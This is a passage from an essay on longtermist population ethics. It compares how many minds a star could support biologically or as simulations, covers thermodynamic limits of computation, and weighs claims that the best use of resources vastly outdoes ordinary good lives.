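The ratio is this large because the simulated minds use all of their star's light, whereas a planet like Earth catches one part in 2.2 billion of it. By Bostrom's figures, each simulated mind needs about as much power and mass as a brain, so the ratio does not imply that computers use energy far better than brains do. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or 38 watts for each of 10²⁵ simulated minds, while a human brain runs on about 20. If the computer weighs as much as Earth, each mind has about 0.6 kilograms of hardware, less than half the weight of a brain.

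The formula V = s × e separates the two effects. Ten billion people on an Earth-like planet use a share s of about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the starlight. Each person has 17 million watts of sunlight, compared with 38 watts for a simulated mind, so e is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. Their product, V, is about 10⁻¹⁵. Most of the ratio therefore comes from assuming that each star supports only ten billion biological people, who leave nearly all its light unused. Bostrom chose that number as a cautious minimum for readers who doubt that minds can run on computers, not as an estimate of how many people a star could support.

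The table shows how the comparison changes if biological people use more of the light. It takes the Sun as a typical star, which is generous.

| Use of one star | Starlight per person | People at one time | Fraction of Bostrom's 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten billion people on one planet | 17 million watts, with the rest unused | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| The same light per person, using all the light | 17 million watts | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.000002 |
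| Dense habitats, using all the light | 100,000 watts | 4 × 10²¹ | 0.0004 |
| Simulated minds | 38 watts | 10²⁵ | 1 |

The dense habitats allow each person about forty times today's average energy use. They are hundreds of billions of times better than Bostrom's planet but still near-zero. To get above 1%, each person would have to live on less than 4,000 watts of starlight, including the light that grows their food.

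Building material might run out before light does. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) studies Dyson spheres, swarms of collectors that surround a star and catch its light. A shell one centimetre thick at Earth's distance from the Sun would take roughly the mass of Earth. The Sun's rocky planets have a combined mass of about two Earths, so 4 × 10²¹ people would have three tonnes each for soil, water, air and walls.

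### From matter to energy

A typical star radiates only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime, according to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017). Fusing all of its hydrogen into helium would release roughly 0.7%. In theory, matter spiralling into a black hole can release between about 6% and 42% of its mass, depending on how fast the hole spins. Converting all of a star's mass into energy would yield about 1,500 times as much energy as its starlight.

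Sandberg and colleagues estimate that stars make up less than 1% of the mass that a civilisation expanding at 99% of the speed of light could reach. Dark matter accounts for about 85% and the thin gas between galaxies for 14%, though it is unclear how much of either anyone could use.

Biological people could make these gains too, since crops would grow as well under lamps powered by a black hole as under a sun. Any civilisation that lives on starlight forgoes the gains, so they do not favour computers over biological people. A civilisation could also start with starlight, switch to these methods later and lose little, because a burnt-out star still has more than 99.9% of the mass-energy it began with.

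### From energy to computation

Computers gain their advantage at the next step, and the usual yardstick for it is *Landauer's limit*. Erasing a bit means forcing a memory cell that could have held 0 or 1 into one known state. Two possibilities become one, so the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so at least that much has to go somewhere else, usually as heat. At temperature T the cost is

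E = kT ln 2,

or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature. Switching one element in a modern computer takes about 10⁻¹⁷ joules according to *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), which is some 3,500 times the limit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats such limits as yardsticks far beyond current hardware.

Wright applies the limit to a whole star. If L is the star's output, T* its surface temperature and T the temperature at which the Dyson sphere radiates its waste heat, the maximum number of erasures per second is

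r = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*).

The factor of 4/3 arises because radiation carries away more entropy than the same energy passed as heat to a surrounding bath. For the Sun and a sphere at 300 kelvin, r is about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ bits erased per second. An arithmetic operation on long numbers erases many bits. If each operation erases 100, the Sun could power 1.7 × 10⁴⁵ operations a second, about 1,700 times Bostrom's figure.

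Cutting a sphere's temperature to a tenth yields about ten times as many erasures but requires ten thousand times the area, because the power radiated per unit area falls with the fourth power of temperature. Bostrom took the figure of 10⁴² from Robert Bradbury's manuscript on "Matrioshka brains", computers built as nested shells in which each shell runs on waste heat from the one inside it. Wright finds that nesting brings little or no benefit and that the best use of limited mass is generally a small, hot sphere.

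Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computation can avoid most erasure. A *reversible* computer keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then retraces its steps to restore the original state. Sandberg and colleagues point out that it still needs energy for new blank memory and for correcting errors, so its energy use never reaches zero. But it could in principle use far less energy than the calculation above assumes.

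### From computation to minds

The number of operations a mind needs is much less certain than the physics. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than thirty experts and compared several methods of estimating it. One method counts signals passing through synapses, the connections between neurons, and allows between 1 and 100 operations per signal. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough, finds estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ plausible, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are required.

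| Operations per second per mind | Minds per star on Bostrom's computer | Minds per star at Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²⁹ | 2 × 10³² |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁷ | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 10²¹ | 10²¹ | 2 × 10²⁴ |

At 10²¹ operations per mind, Bostrom's computer would support fewer people than the dense habitats. On the other estimates, it would support at least 2,500 times as many people as the habitats.

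Brains give some evidence of how much room for improvement there is, but estimates of how far they are from Landauer's limit differ enormously. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) attributes about 3 watts of the brain's power to computing and communication and calculates a theoretical minimum of 2.37 watts, which would leave almost no room for improvement. But this calculation assumes that the brain does the equivalent of 6 × 10¹⁸ high-precision arithmetic operations a second and erases 128 bits for each. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) uses a simple model of neurons in which each firing loses about one bit. The whole brain then loses 10¹¹ bits a second, which would require less than a billionth of a watt at Landauer's limit. Sandberg calls this bound very weak.

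The low estimates may still be too high. Carlsmith uses a computer chip to show how counting parts can mislead. Assuming one operation per transistor per clock tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, about 200,000 times what the chip can actually do. Tarsney adds that a simulation might model only the cerebral cortex in detail, or use minds built quite differently from ours.

But Carlsmith estimates the computation needed to perform tasks as well as a brain does. Bostrom's argument requires simulated people who have experiences like ours, and a program that matches human performance with 10¹⁵ operations might have no experiences. If experience depends on details of brain chemistry that task performance does not require, simulating these people could take far more operations.

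### Waiting for a colder universe

Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. Sandberg and colleagues propose that a civilisation that wants as much computation as possible should gather its resources and then lie dormant. The background radiation is now at about 3 kelvin and will approach a final temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in some 1.4 trillion years. A joule could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. By this estimate, the mass of Earth alone could then power more computation than the whole observable universe could now.

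Their more realistic case gives a much smaller gain. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, quantum tunnelling replaces heat as the main cause of memory errors, so further cooling no longer reduces them. The universe will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years, and the gain from waiting until then is a factor of about 300 million. Using up a supercluster's ordinary matter at that temperature would take 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years, and protons may not last that long.

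Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a civilisation has no reason to wait. Erasing memory uses up *negentropy*, the gap between a system's entropy and the most it could have. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasure and push the unwanted entropy into the cold object, until the two reach the same temperature. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of memory, whatever the temperature of the background radiation. The present universe is full of temperature differences, and a civilisation can use them now without losing anything later, as long as it does not dump the entropy into the background radiation.

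Waiting pays only once the civilisation controls all accessible matter and has brought it to a single temperature T_R. It can then erase at most

N = C / (k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

bits by letting heat flow to a background at temperature T, where C is the heat capacity of the matter. When T is very low, N is nearly proportional to 1/T, so patience is worthwhile. Sandberg had confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarised the original argument fairly. Their objection defeats the case for sleeping now, but it leaves open a large bonus at the very end, which they doubt would survive a more realistic model of the cosmos.

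A universe of human beings living under ordinary starlight would lose much of any such bonus, because stars keep releasing entropy into the background while it is still warm. But this does not justify multiplying Bostrom's ratio by another 10³⁰, because, as Bennett and colleagues note, the incentive to wait applies to any activity that needs negentropy. A biological civilisation with near-perfect engines could in principle recycle its waste heat and make its supplies last longer in the same way.

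### If digital minds feel nothing

All these comparisons assume that simulated people have experiences. If they do not, Bostrom's computer has zero efficiency on any view that values only experience. The densely settled biological universe, whose efficiency is 0.04% of the highest in the table, might then be the best feasible future.

Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether digital minds could have experiences. Functionalists hold that the right pattern of information processing is enough, whatever carries it out, so an accurate simulation of a brain would have the same experiences as the original brain. Others think experience depends on something in living bodies, such as metabolism, or on the physical structure of the brain, which a chip running a program does not share. Observing behaviour cannot easily resolve the disagreement, because an accurate simulation would report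 having experiences in either case.

On a linear view, a small chance that functionalists are right is enough to favour the computers. The unit of value is one good human life on both hypotheses, so we can compare expected numbers of lives. With 10²⁵ simulated minds against 4 × 10²¹ people in dense habitats, the computers support more expected lives if the probability that simulated minds have experiences is above 0.04%. At 10%, they support 250 times as many, but there is also a 90% chance that nobody in that universe feels anything.

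A civilisation could hedge by giving half its stars to each kind of mind, which would achieve about half of what was possible whichever hypothesis is true. On a linear view, this gives up nearly half the expected lives to avoid the risk of getting none. Research might be a better hedge. If energy can be extracted from burnt-out stars, a civilisation could live biologically for billions of years while it investigated the question and still have nearly all of its mass left.

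### If extra lives add nothing

Some moral views deny that creating more happy people makes the world better. Bostrom considers a *person-affecting* form of utilitarianism, on which we have obligations mainly to people who exist or will come to exist. On this view, it is no loss if the simulated minds never exist. Extinction would be bad because it would cut about forty years from each existing life, a harm that Bostrom compares to those of poverty and disease.

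Resources still matter on this view if people alive today could use them. Bostrom thinks we should assign at least a 1% chance to some of them living long enough to do so, and that they might gain billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds. But 10²² star systems shared among eight billion people come to more than a trillion each, so the inefficiency of a biological body would hardly limit its owner, unless they wanted to experience much more than one subjective year per calendar year.

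Average utilitarianism is also indifferent to the extra minds if every life is equally good and there is no background population to change the average. However, the ratio can matter even on views that value more than the number of lives. Bostrom grants that diversity may be part of what makes a future good, and that each additional life may add less diversity than the last. As long as some other significant part of the good keeps adding up across lives, leaving nearly all the starlight unused is still an enormous loss.

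## A universe given to the single best use, and how far it outdoes ordinary good lives

The number of minds doesn't measure how good their lives are, and a civilisation that wanted as much value as possible from every star would care about both. On a linear view, once it had found the best use of a star, it would use every star that way.

### Why a linear view picks one use

Suppose a civilisation has R units of resources, and the best way of arranging a unit yields value m. A linear view adds up the value of each unit, so the total can't exceed R × m, and it reaches that only if every unit is arranged to yield m. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that, unless several arrangements tie exactly, which they think unlikely, there must be a single most efficient arrangement, and a best possible future would repeat it as often as it could. They leave the size of the arrangement open. It might be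 a planet with an epoch-long history, or a brief, simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

The size matters because a view can be linear across galaxies and still value variety within each one. On such a view, the best universe would repeat a whole varied galaxy. A uniform universe fits views that value each experience separately, most clearly hedonism, which holds that only pleasure and pain make lives go well or badly.

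For a hedonist, the best use of resources is hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, starts with very efficient computers that simulate animal nervous systems. Engineers could then strip the programs down to the features that produce the most pleasure on given hardware. If a civilisation devoted even a modest part of a galaxy to the result, all human and animal life would add a negligible amount to the hedonist's total. Shulman thinks computers built for other purposes would also matter less by orders of magnitude.

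People who value knowledge or friendship for its own sake would want something other than hedonium, which they might consider almost worthless. Forethought's 2026 paper therefore uses the neutral word *valorium* for whatever good yields the most moral value per unit of resources, if there is one.

None of this shows that the best use is much better than the others. The runner-up could be 99% as good.

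### The extremity claim

The 2026 paper gives the name *Extremity of the Best* to the claim that the most efficient use of resources produces far more value per unit than almost all other likely uses. MacAskill and Assadi make this exact with three probability distributions:

- D is the distribution of the efficiency of future uses of resources that present evidence best supports, assuming no near-term extinction.
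- D* keeps only the uses with positive value, and leaves out any use at least 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile of D.
- D° keeps only the uses at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient use in D.

The extremity claim is that the mean value of ordinary uses that do some good (D*) is less than a thousandth of the mean value of the best uses (D°).

This claim is very demanding, because a few fairly good uses can raise the average considerably. Suppose one in a hundred of the uses in D* reaches 10% of the best efficiency and the rest are practically worthless. The average is then at least 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the claim is false. The table gives other combinations that would also make it false.

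| Efficiency of the better ordinary uses | How common they need to be |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 50% | 1 in 500 |

This gives little reason for optimism about the future. The average in every row is still only 0.1%, so a civilisation that spread its resources in the same way would be well inside the near-zero band. Even if the claim is false, most likely futures could still be nearly worthless compared with the best.

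The claim can also be true when ordinary uses are quite good, because of an oddity in how D* is defined. Suppose half of all uses reach 50% efficiency, almost all the rest are practically worthless, and one in two thousand is the best possible. The 99.9th percentile of D is then 50%, so D* leaves out everything above 45%. That removes the better half of uses, so the claim is true even though half of all resources go to uses half as good as the best. The problem disappears if more than one unit in a thousand goes to the best use, since the 99.9th percentile is then the maximum. MacAskill and Assadi expect some agents to aim for the maximum, but they do not say what share of resources those agents will control.

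Efficiency is the number of minds per unit of energy multiplied by the value of each mind's life, so increasing each 32-fold would increase efficiency about a thousandfold. Bostrom's simulated minds would outnumber the people in the dense habitats considered earlier by a factor of 2,500. If most future people live biologically and simulated minds have experiences, the claim may hold even if the simulated lives are no better. If most future minds run on efficient computers, the quality of their experiences must account for most of the difference.

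### Possible uses and likely uses

One argument for the extremity claim is that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, which is surely true, since nearly all are dust, gas or rubble. But this doesn't show that almost all *likely* uses are worthless, because future civilisations will choose from a tiny fraction of the possible uses, and they will not choose at random. Forethought's paper compares the argument to saying that General Motors is very unlikely to produce a working car because almost no arrangement of matter is a working car.

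MacAskill had come close to making this argument himself. In a footnote to the 2025 essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill say that the vast majority of possible uses have essentially no value, and they use this to support the idea that few uses come near the best. The 2026 paper calls it spurious to infer which uses are likely from which are possible.

According to the same footnote, if value is the product of performance on many dimensions, its distribution will be heavy-tailed. The essay has a simple model of this kind for whole futures, in which each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five independent factors, the average is about 0.03 and the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48, roughly fifteen times the average. The average falls below a thousandth of the maximum only with ten or more factors, since (1/2)¹⁰ is 1/1,024. The model also assumes that the factors vary independently,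 but people who take care to make lives free will probably take some care to make them happy.

MacAskill and Assadi think little can be settled by reasoning alone, but they offer some constraints on the distribution of efficiency. Efficiency can be negative, which rules out many standard heavy-tailed distributions in their usual form, because they allow only positive values. It also has a maximum, at least if value depends on computation, because a unit of resources can support only a limited amount of computation. The distribution should also have some extra probability at both ends, since some agents will try to do as much good as possible and a much smaller number may try to do as much harm as possible.

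Even a heavy tail would not be enough to establish the claim. Suppose the positive uses follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their natural logarithms follow a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 2. If the best feasible use is 1,000 times as efficient as the median, the best uses are about 150 times as good as the average of D*, and the claim fails. If it is 10,000 times as efficient, the ratio is about 1,500 and the claim holds. The two distributions are practically identical except at the very top, so we could not tell them apart with any amount of evidence about ordinary uses.

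### What people say about their best experiences

Both Forethought papers quote Bertrand Russell and Fyodor Dostoevsky. Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. Ten years is about 300 million seconds, so taken literally, five seconds of that bliss were worth 60 million times as much as five ordinary seconds. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that both writers were exaggerating, and doubt that either would have died a decade earlier for one more such experience.

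Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, tried to collect such comparisons more systematically. They hypothesize that the most intense pleasures and pains humans can experience are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. In 2019 they surveyed people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After they removed 13 likely bots, 97 respondents remained, aged 21 to 64.

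Respondents named their three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences, described the most intense of each, and rated them on a sliding scale from 0 to 10. They then said how many times more intense the top experience was than the second. The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain. In the cleaned sample of 77, at least three quarters answered 1.5 or more.

If each step is a factor of two, seven steps span more than a factor of a hundred. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think such large gaps at the top would be hard to explain if the whole range of experience were narrow. They also simulated people who recall 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences, and found the answers fitted a lognormal distribution better than a normal one. However, they first rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, so the simulation compares the shapes of the distributions, not the sizes of the ratios.

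A hundredfold range from the mildest experiences to the best would fall far short of the extremity claim, which compares the best with the average. In a Pareto distribution, the share of experiences above a given intensity falls as a fixed power of that intensity, and the ratio between someone's top two experiences does not depend on how many they have had. A median ratio of 2 means that half as many experiences exceed any given level as exceed half that level. If such a distribution covered a hundredfold range, the best experiences would be only about 21 times as good as the average of the rest. For them to be a thousand times as good, the range would have to be about 7,000-fold.

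The answers may not mean much, because nearly nine in ten respondents gave a larger ratio than their own ratings implied. For example, someone might rate two experiences 10 and 9, which implies a ratio of 1.1, but call the first twice as intense. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people use such scales evenly up to about 8 or 9 and then squeeze all the more intense experiences into the rest of the scale. Or people may just say "twice" when they mean "a lot more". The paper acknowledges that respondents may exaggerate, struggle with numbers or misremember, and recommends a larger survey. It also points out that memories probably understate what people are capable of feeling, since most people have not had the most intense experiences open to them.

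### Evidence from psychophysics

Weber's law gives some reason to expect a narrower range. Under this law, the smallest change people can notice in a stimulus is proportional to its existing intensity. For example, people notice a small weight added to a letter but not the same weight added to a suitcase. Fechner's law is a stronger claim, that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling adds the same amount. If pleasure grew this way, even enormous improvements in its causes would increase it only modestly.

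Berkovich and Meiran (2023), in *Pleasant Emotional Feelings Follow One of the Most Basic Psychophysical Laws*, asked people whether pictures chosen to evoke emotion made them feel pleasant or unpleasant. They estimated the intensity of the feelings from a model of how people make such judgements. The more pleasant the feeling, the less precisely people registered it, as Weber's law predicts. According to PsyPost's *Intriguing new study reveals positive emotions follow a classical psychophysical law*, there were few participants, almost all of them young women, and pictures can evoke only a limited range of intensity.

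Unpleasant feelings had not followed the law in earlier results, but Berkovich and Meiran's *Both Pleasant and Unpleasant Emotional Feelings Follow Weber's Law* (2024) found that this depended on the question. When undergraduates without depression were asked about positive feeling, only pleasantness followed the law. When they were asked about negative feeling, only unpleasantness did.

These experiments are weak evidence against a heavy tail. They measure how precisely people register their feelings, and inferring a logarithmic scale of pleasure from that requires Fechner's assumption that every just noticeable difference adds the same amount of feeling. Some sensations also don't grow logarithmically with the stimulus. In the psychologist S. S. Stevens's experiments, the felt strength of an electric shock through the fingers rose with about the 3.5th power of the current, so doubling the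 current made it feel about eleven times as strong.

MacAskill and Assadi add that pleasure could be logarithmic within each kind of experience and still vary enormously between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, but holding one newborn may be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream.

Knutsson (2017) points out in a reply to Shulman that a hedonistic utilitarian wants the largest sum of pleasure, which need not involve the most intense pleasure. If pleasure grew with the logarithm of the energy a mind used, dividing the energy among more minds would produce more pleasure in total, at least until the fixed amount of energy needed to run each mind took up too much of its share. Hedonium would then consist of vast numbers of mild pleasures. It could still be thousands of times as efficient as a human life, because each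 pleasure would use so little energy.

### Ten good years or a chance of the best

People's choices also provide evidence. In MacAskill and Assadi's straw polls, people were generally unwilling to accept a 50% chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, but this may only have been because they didn't want to die. The 2026 paper therefore offers two choices in which nobody dies early. In both, the safe option is ten years continuously as good as the best experiences of your life so far.

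In the first choice, the alternative is a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years of zero net wellbeing, which is no better or worse than being unconscious. In the second, the alternative is three days of the best possible experience, or 1/1,217 of the ten years, followed by zero wellbeing for the rest. MacAskill and Assadi think that in both cases the guarantee is intuitively better, or it is at least unclear which option is better. Those intuitions imply that the best possible experience is not much more than a thousand times as good as the best that people have now. They add that this may reflect a lack of imagination.

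The intuitions are weaker evidence against the extremity claim than they seem, because the safe option is ten years at the level of the best moments of a life, while the claim compares the best use with the average of ordinary uses. If an ordinary good hour is worth a fiftieth of the best hour of someone's life, the best possible experience has to be only twenty times as good as that peak to be a thousand times as good as the ordinary hour. Few people have a firm intuition against a factor of twenty. The choices also keep the number of minds fixed, so intuitions about them are no evidence of how many blissful minds could run on the energy one human needs.

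The way pleasure and pain evolved is a reason to think the peak could be much higher than anything people have felt. Evolution selected them because they helped animals survive and reproduce, not because they produced the greatest possible wellbeing. According to the 2026 paper, a person can be killed within minutes and lose all chance of reproducing, but can't gain anything comparable in that time, which is why terrible pain is so much easier to induce than rapturous joy. Beings with a different history or design might feel joys as good as the worst human misery is bad.

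Gómez-Emilsson and Percy consider an evolutionary argument that the peak intensity of feeling is low. If intense feelings use more energy, natural selection should have made them only just strong enough to drive action. They reply that the brain has to combine many separate motives, and needs a wide range of intensity in case all of them coincide. This dispute is about human beings, so the evolutionary argument gives no reason to expect a low peak in artificial minds, but that doesn't show how high their peak is.

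### From likely to unknown

In 2025, Moorhouse and MacAskill considered a heavy tail likely, partly because wealth, city sizes and scientific citations are all heavy-tailed. They inferred from the survey and the two writers' reports that the value of experiences is heavy-tailed too. The 2026 paper cites the same survey and writers, but weighs them against considerations from psychophysics and gambles, and recommends agnosticism even if hedonism is true.

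It is even less certain about other theories of wellbeing. Someone could create a being that wants a wonderful life far more than any human wants anything. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, this being might gain far more than we do when it gets that life, or it might just get less than we do out of an ordinary good life. Settling which is true requires a way to compare satisfaction between minds. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, it is equally unclear how to tell whether the deepest appreciation of the most beautiful possible object is a thousand times as good as an ordinary person's enjoyment of a sunset.

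The two papers disagree less than the words "likely" and "agnostic" suggest, because they set different tests. The test in the 2025 essay is whether only a small fraction of uses exceed 50% of the best efficiency, which would make a mostly-great future a narrow target. A best use three times as good as nearly everything else would be enough to meet it. The test in the 2026 paper is a factor of a thousand. Someone could reasonably think the first test is probably met and have no idea about the second, and the evidence on experience supports roughly that combination.

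### Does uncertainty make the tail heavy?

Moorhouse and MacAskill have another argument, which would make much of this evidence unnecessary. They say that anyone who is merely uncertain whether the distribution is heavy-tailed should have an expected distribution that is heavy-tailed, and cite the economist Martin Weitzman's work on catastrophic climate change as an example. If p is the probability that the tail is heavy, the chance that a use has efficiency above x is

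P(X > x) = p × P_heavy(X > x) + (1 − p) × P_light(X > x).

As x increases, the light-tailed term shrinks faster than the heavy-tailed one. For any p above zero, the heavy-tailed term therefore accounts for almost all the remaining probability once x is large enough. This reasoning is valid for unbounded distributions, but efficiency has a maximum, and x may have to exceed it before the heavy-tailed term dominates.

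Reaching the extremity claim also requires averaging over hypotheses about how good the best use is, and the result depends on the unit of value. Suppose the best use is equally likely to be 10 times or 10,000 times as good as an ordinary good life that uses the same resources.

| What counts as 1 | What is averaged | If the best is 10 times as good | If it is 10,000 times as good | Average | Implied ratio of best to ordinary |
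|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary good life | Value of the best use | 10 | 10,000 | 5,005 | 5,005 |
| The best use | Value of an ordinary life | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 20 |

The extremity claim comes out true in expectation in the first row and false in the second, on exactly the same beliefs.

The first row seems right for a convinced hedonist who is unsure only about what technology can achieve. We know roughly what an ordinary good hour feels like, so we can sensibly measure unfamiliar pleasures against it. Even a modest chance of an enormous upside is then a good reason to look for the best use. But when we are unsure which theory of value is true, an hour of pleasure can't serve as a common unit. Forethought's 2026 paper finds that the extremity claim may hold in expectation if all theories agree on the value of some ordinary difference, such as a stubbed toe, or on how widely value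 varies across outcomes, but it presents both methods only tentatively.

The paper's main objection is that the argument extends to factors far beyond a thousand. Anyone who takes the thousandfold hypothesis seriously should also consider a factor of a hundred thousand, then one of ten billion. Suppose the first hypothesis, with a factor of 10, has a probability of 90%, and that at each step the factor rises a hundredfold while the probability falls to a tenth. The contributions to the expected value are 9, 90, 900 and so on, so the most extreme hypothesis always dominates, as in the St Petersburg game. The contributions would stop growing only if the probability fell to a hundredth at each step, and MacAskill and Assadi see no reason for it to fall that fast. The physical limit on computation does little to limit the factor, because nobody knows how much value the best computation would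 produce.

In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence plausibly supports a distribution over the future's value that has no defined expectation. Expected value theory would then be unable to rank any real option above any other. So if the argument from uncertainty is taken this far, it does not show that the best use is worth pursuing above everything else.

Uncertainty also does not make it more probable that ordinary lives are nearly worthless by comparison. In the example, there is still an even chance that they achieve a tenth of the best efficiency, which is ten times the near-zero threshold.

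### Pleasure, pain and negative efficiency

The extremity claim does not cover uses with negative value, although whatever makes the best uses extreme might do the same for the worst. Shulman estimates the net pleasure from settling a galaxy as the expected amount of hedonium times H, minus the expected amount of dolorium times D, where H is the pleasure that hedonium yields per joule or per computation and D is the pain that dolorium yields. Shulman argues that we should assume H = D by default. If pleasure and pain involve memory, decision-making and conscious reflection, they require all three to a similar degree. The reasons animals evolved to have more to fear than to enjoy do not apply to hardware built to produce either pleasure or pain.

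In a comment on the essay, Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pleasure might correspond to rarer, more ordered states that take more energy to maintain. Shulman replied that evolution linked pain to injury because injury threatens reproduction, and an artificial mind would not need to have that link.

If H = D, a civilisation that spends everything on dolorium has an efficiency of −1 for a hedonist who weighs pleasure and pain equally, and whether the future is good or bad depends only on whether it contains more hedonium or dolorium. Shulman finds this encouraging, because quite weak benevolence might be enough to produce more hedonium than dolorium, or some agents might turn themselves into hedonium for their own enjoyment. If D is larger than H, a smaller amount of dolorium can outweigh the hedonium. A civilisation that gives 90% of its resources to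 hedonium and 1% to dolorium has an efficiency of 0.89 if D equals H, 0.8 if D is ten times H, and −0.1 if D is a hundred times H.

Knutsson replies that nobody has said what H and D measure. Comparing the energy efficiency of fear and pride would first require a unit of each, and Knutsson thinks pleasure and pain raise much the same problem. One proposed unit is the just noticeable difference, but it is unclear what this would mean for optimised hardware, and a machine that produced as many such differences as possible might not strike us as suffering very badly. Shulman says the symmetry seems to hold if one looks at choices and at the number of neuron-equivalents involved. Knutsson asks how existing data on choices could show this, and how anyone could count the neurons behind equal amounts of pleasure and pain without first knowing which amounts are equal.

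Moen, in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, defends part of what Shulman needs by arguing that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. This would put them on one scale, but it would not show that a step up takes as much energy as a step down. The Center for Reducing Suffering, in its *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection*, doubts that the scale extends equally far both ways. On some Epicurean views, the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. Hedonium would then be no better than painless matter, while dolorium would be as bad as ever.

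Knutsson's doubts about units also cast doubt on the extremity claim and the survey, since both rely on one experience being some number of times as good as another. Defining value by gambles avoids part of the problem, because anyone who can say what chance of a dolorium universe they would accept for a chance of a hedonium universe has an exchange rate between the two, without any unit of pleasure. But that rate expresses a moral judgement, and people who agree on all the physics can disagree about it. Shulman partly accepts this, and would use the trades people would make between hedonium and dolorium to distinguish ordinary hedonistic utilitarians from those who give more weight to suffering.

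Knutsson also notes that H and D leave out the resources needed to design and build the hardware. Even if hedonium and dolorium yield equal amounts of happiness and suffering per joule, dolorium may take fewer resources to make or be easier to make. This could change how much of each a civilisation produces, though not the efficiency of either.

Even a small amount of dolorium, the worst use of resources, might be enough to matter. Suppose the best use is a thousand times as good as ordinary good lives, and dolorium is as bad as the best use is good. A civilisation that gives 99.9% of its resources to ordinary good lives and 0.1% to dolorium then has a total value just below zero. If ordinary lives instead reach 10% of the best efficiency, the same amount of dolorium cancels only about 1% of their value.

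## Rich people living for themselves

Most people today want good lives for themselves and those close to them, and enormous wealth might let them have that. Few would choose to fill the universe with hedonium. According to Forethought's 2025 essay *Convergence and Compromise*, the people who decide how society goes could be millions or even billions of times richer than their counterparts today. Suppose such people own the reachable universe, each pursues their own interests, and nobody optimises for the good. Their lives may well be wonderful, but the efficiency of their civilisation depends mostly on what they do with the rest of their property.

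If a hundred billion people, the population of common-sense utopia, shared 10²² star systems equally, each would own a hundred billion of them, about a fifth of a galaxy. The earlier estimate was that dense habitats around a single star could house 4 × 10²¹ people. On a linear view, someone living alone on such an estate would need a life worth 4 × 10³⁰ ordinary good lives to achieve even 1% of the value of building those habitats around all its stars. Self-interest can therefore lead to high efficiency only if it gives owners a reason to fill their estates with flourishing minds.

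### From wealth to value

Adam Smith observed that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker, not to their benevolence. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether value could arise in the same way. Hardly anyone has set out to make the whole world rich, yet it is vastly richer than it was a few centuries ago, because two people who trade for their own gain can both end up better off. Reaching such a specific outcome without aiming at it would normally be an extraordinary coincidence, but trade explains it. Similarly, a ship can reach the right island with a crew who care only about their wages, if they have to do their jobs to get paid.

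Trade protects people who can refuse a bad bargain. But someone who does not exist yet has nothing to offer in return for being created, and a mind that someone else designs and owns may be unable to refuse its work. Some things may also be valuable without being good for anyone, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give nature and beauty as examples. On some egalitarian views, making well-off people better off can make the world worse by increasing inequality.

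Markets also depend on discontent, because people make money by supplying what others notice they lack. But a civilisation could lose most of its potential value without any of its members minding. People today are not unhappy about there being too few people, and future people might engineer their own preferences to be perfectly satisfied with mediocre circumstances.

Efficiency compares how resources are used with their best feasible use, not with the past, so an economy can be a hundred times richer than its predecessor and still produce a small fraction of what it could. MacAskill and Moorhouse are also not sure that self-interest would, in the long run, create nearly as much wealth as a selfless drive to enrich the whole world.

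### Christiano's doubts

In the 2013 essay that compared self-interested bargaining with deliberate altruism, Christiano doubted that self-interest would lead people to create as many happy people as they could. The history of family size supports his doubt, since birth rates have fallen as countries have grown rich. Forethought calculates that the United States would now have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman, which it did in the late nineteenth century. To a total utilitarian, this shortfall may be an enormous loss of good lives, though most Americans do not experience it as a loss.

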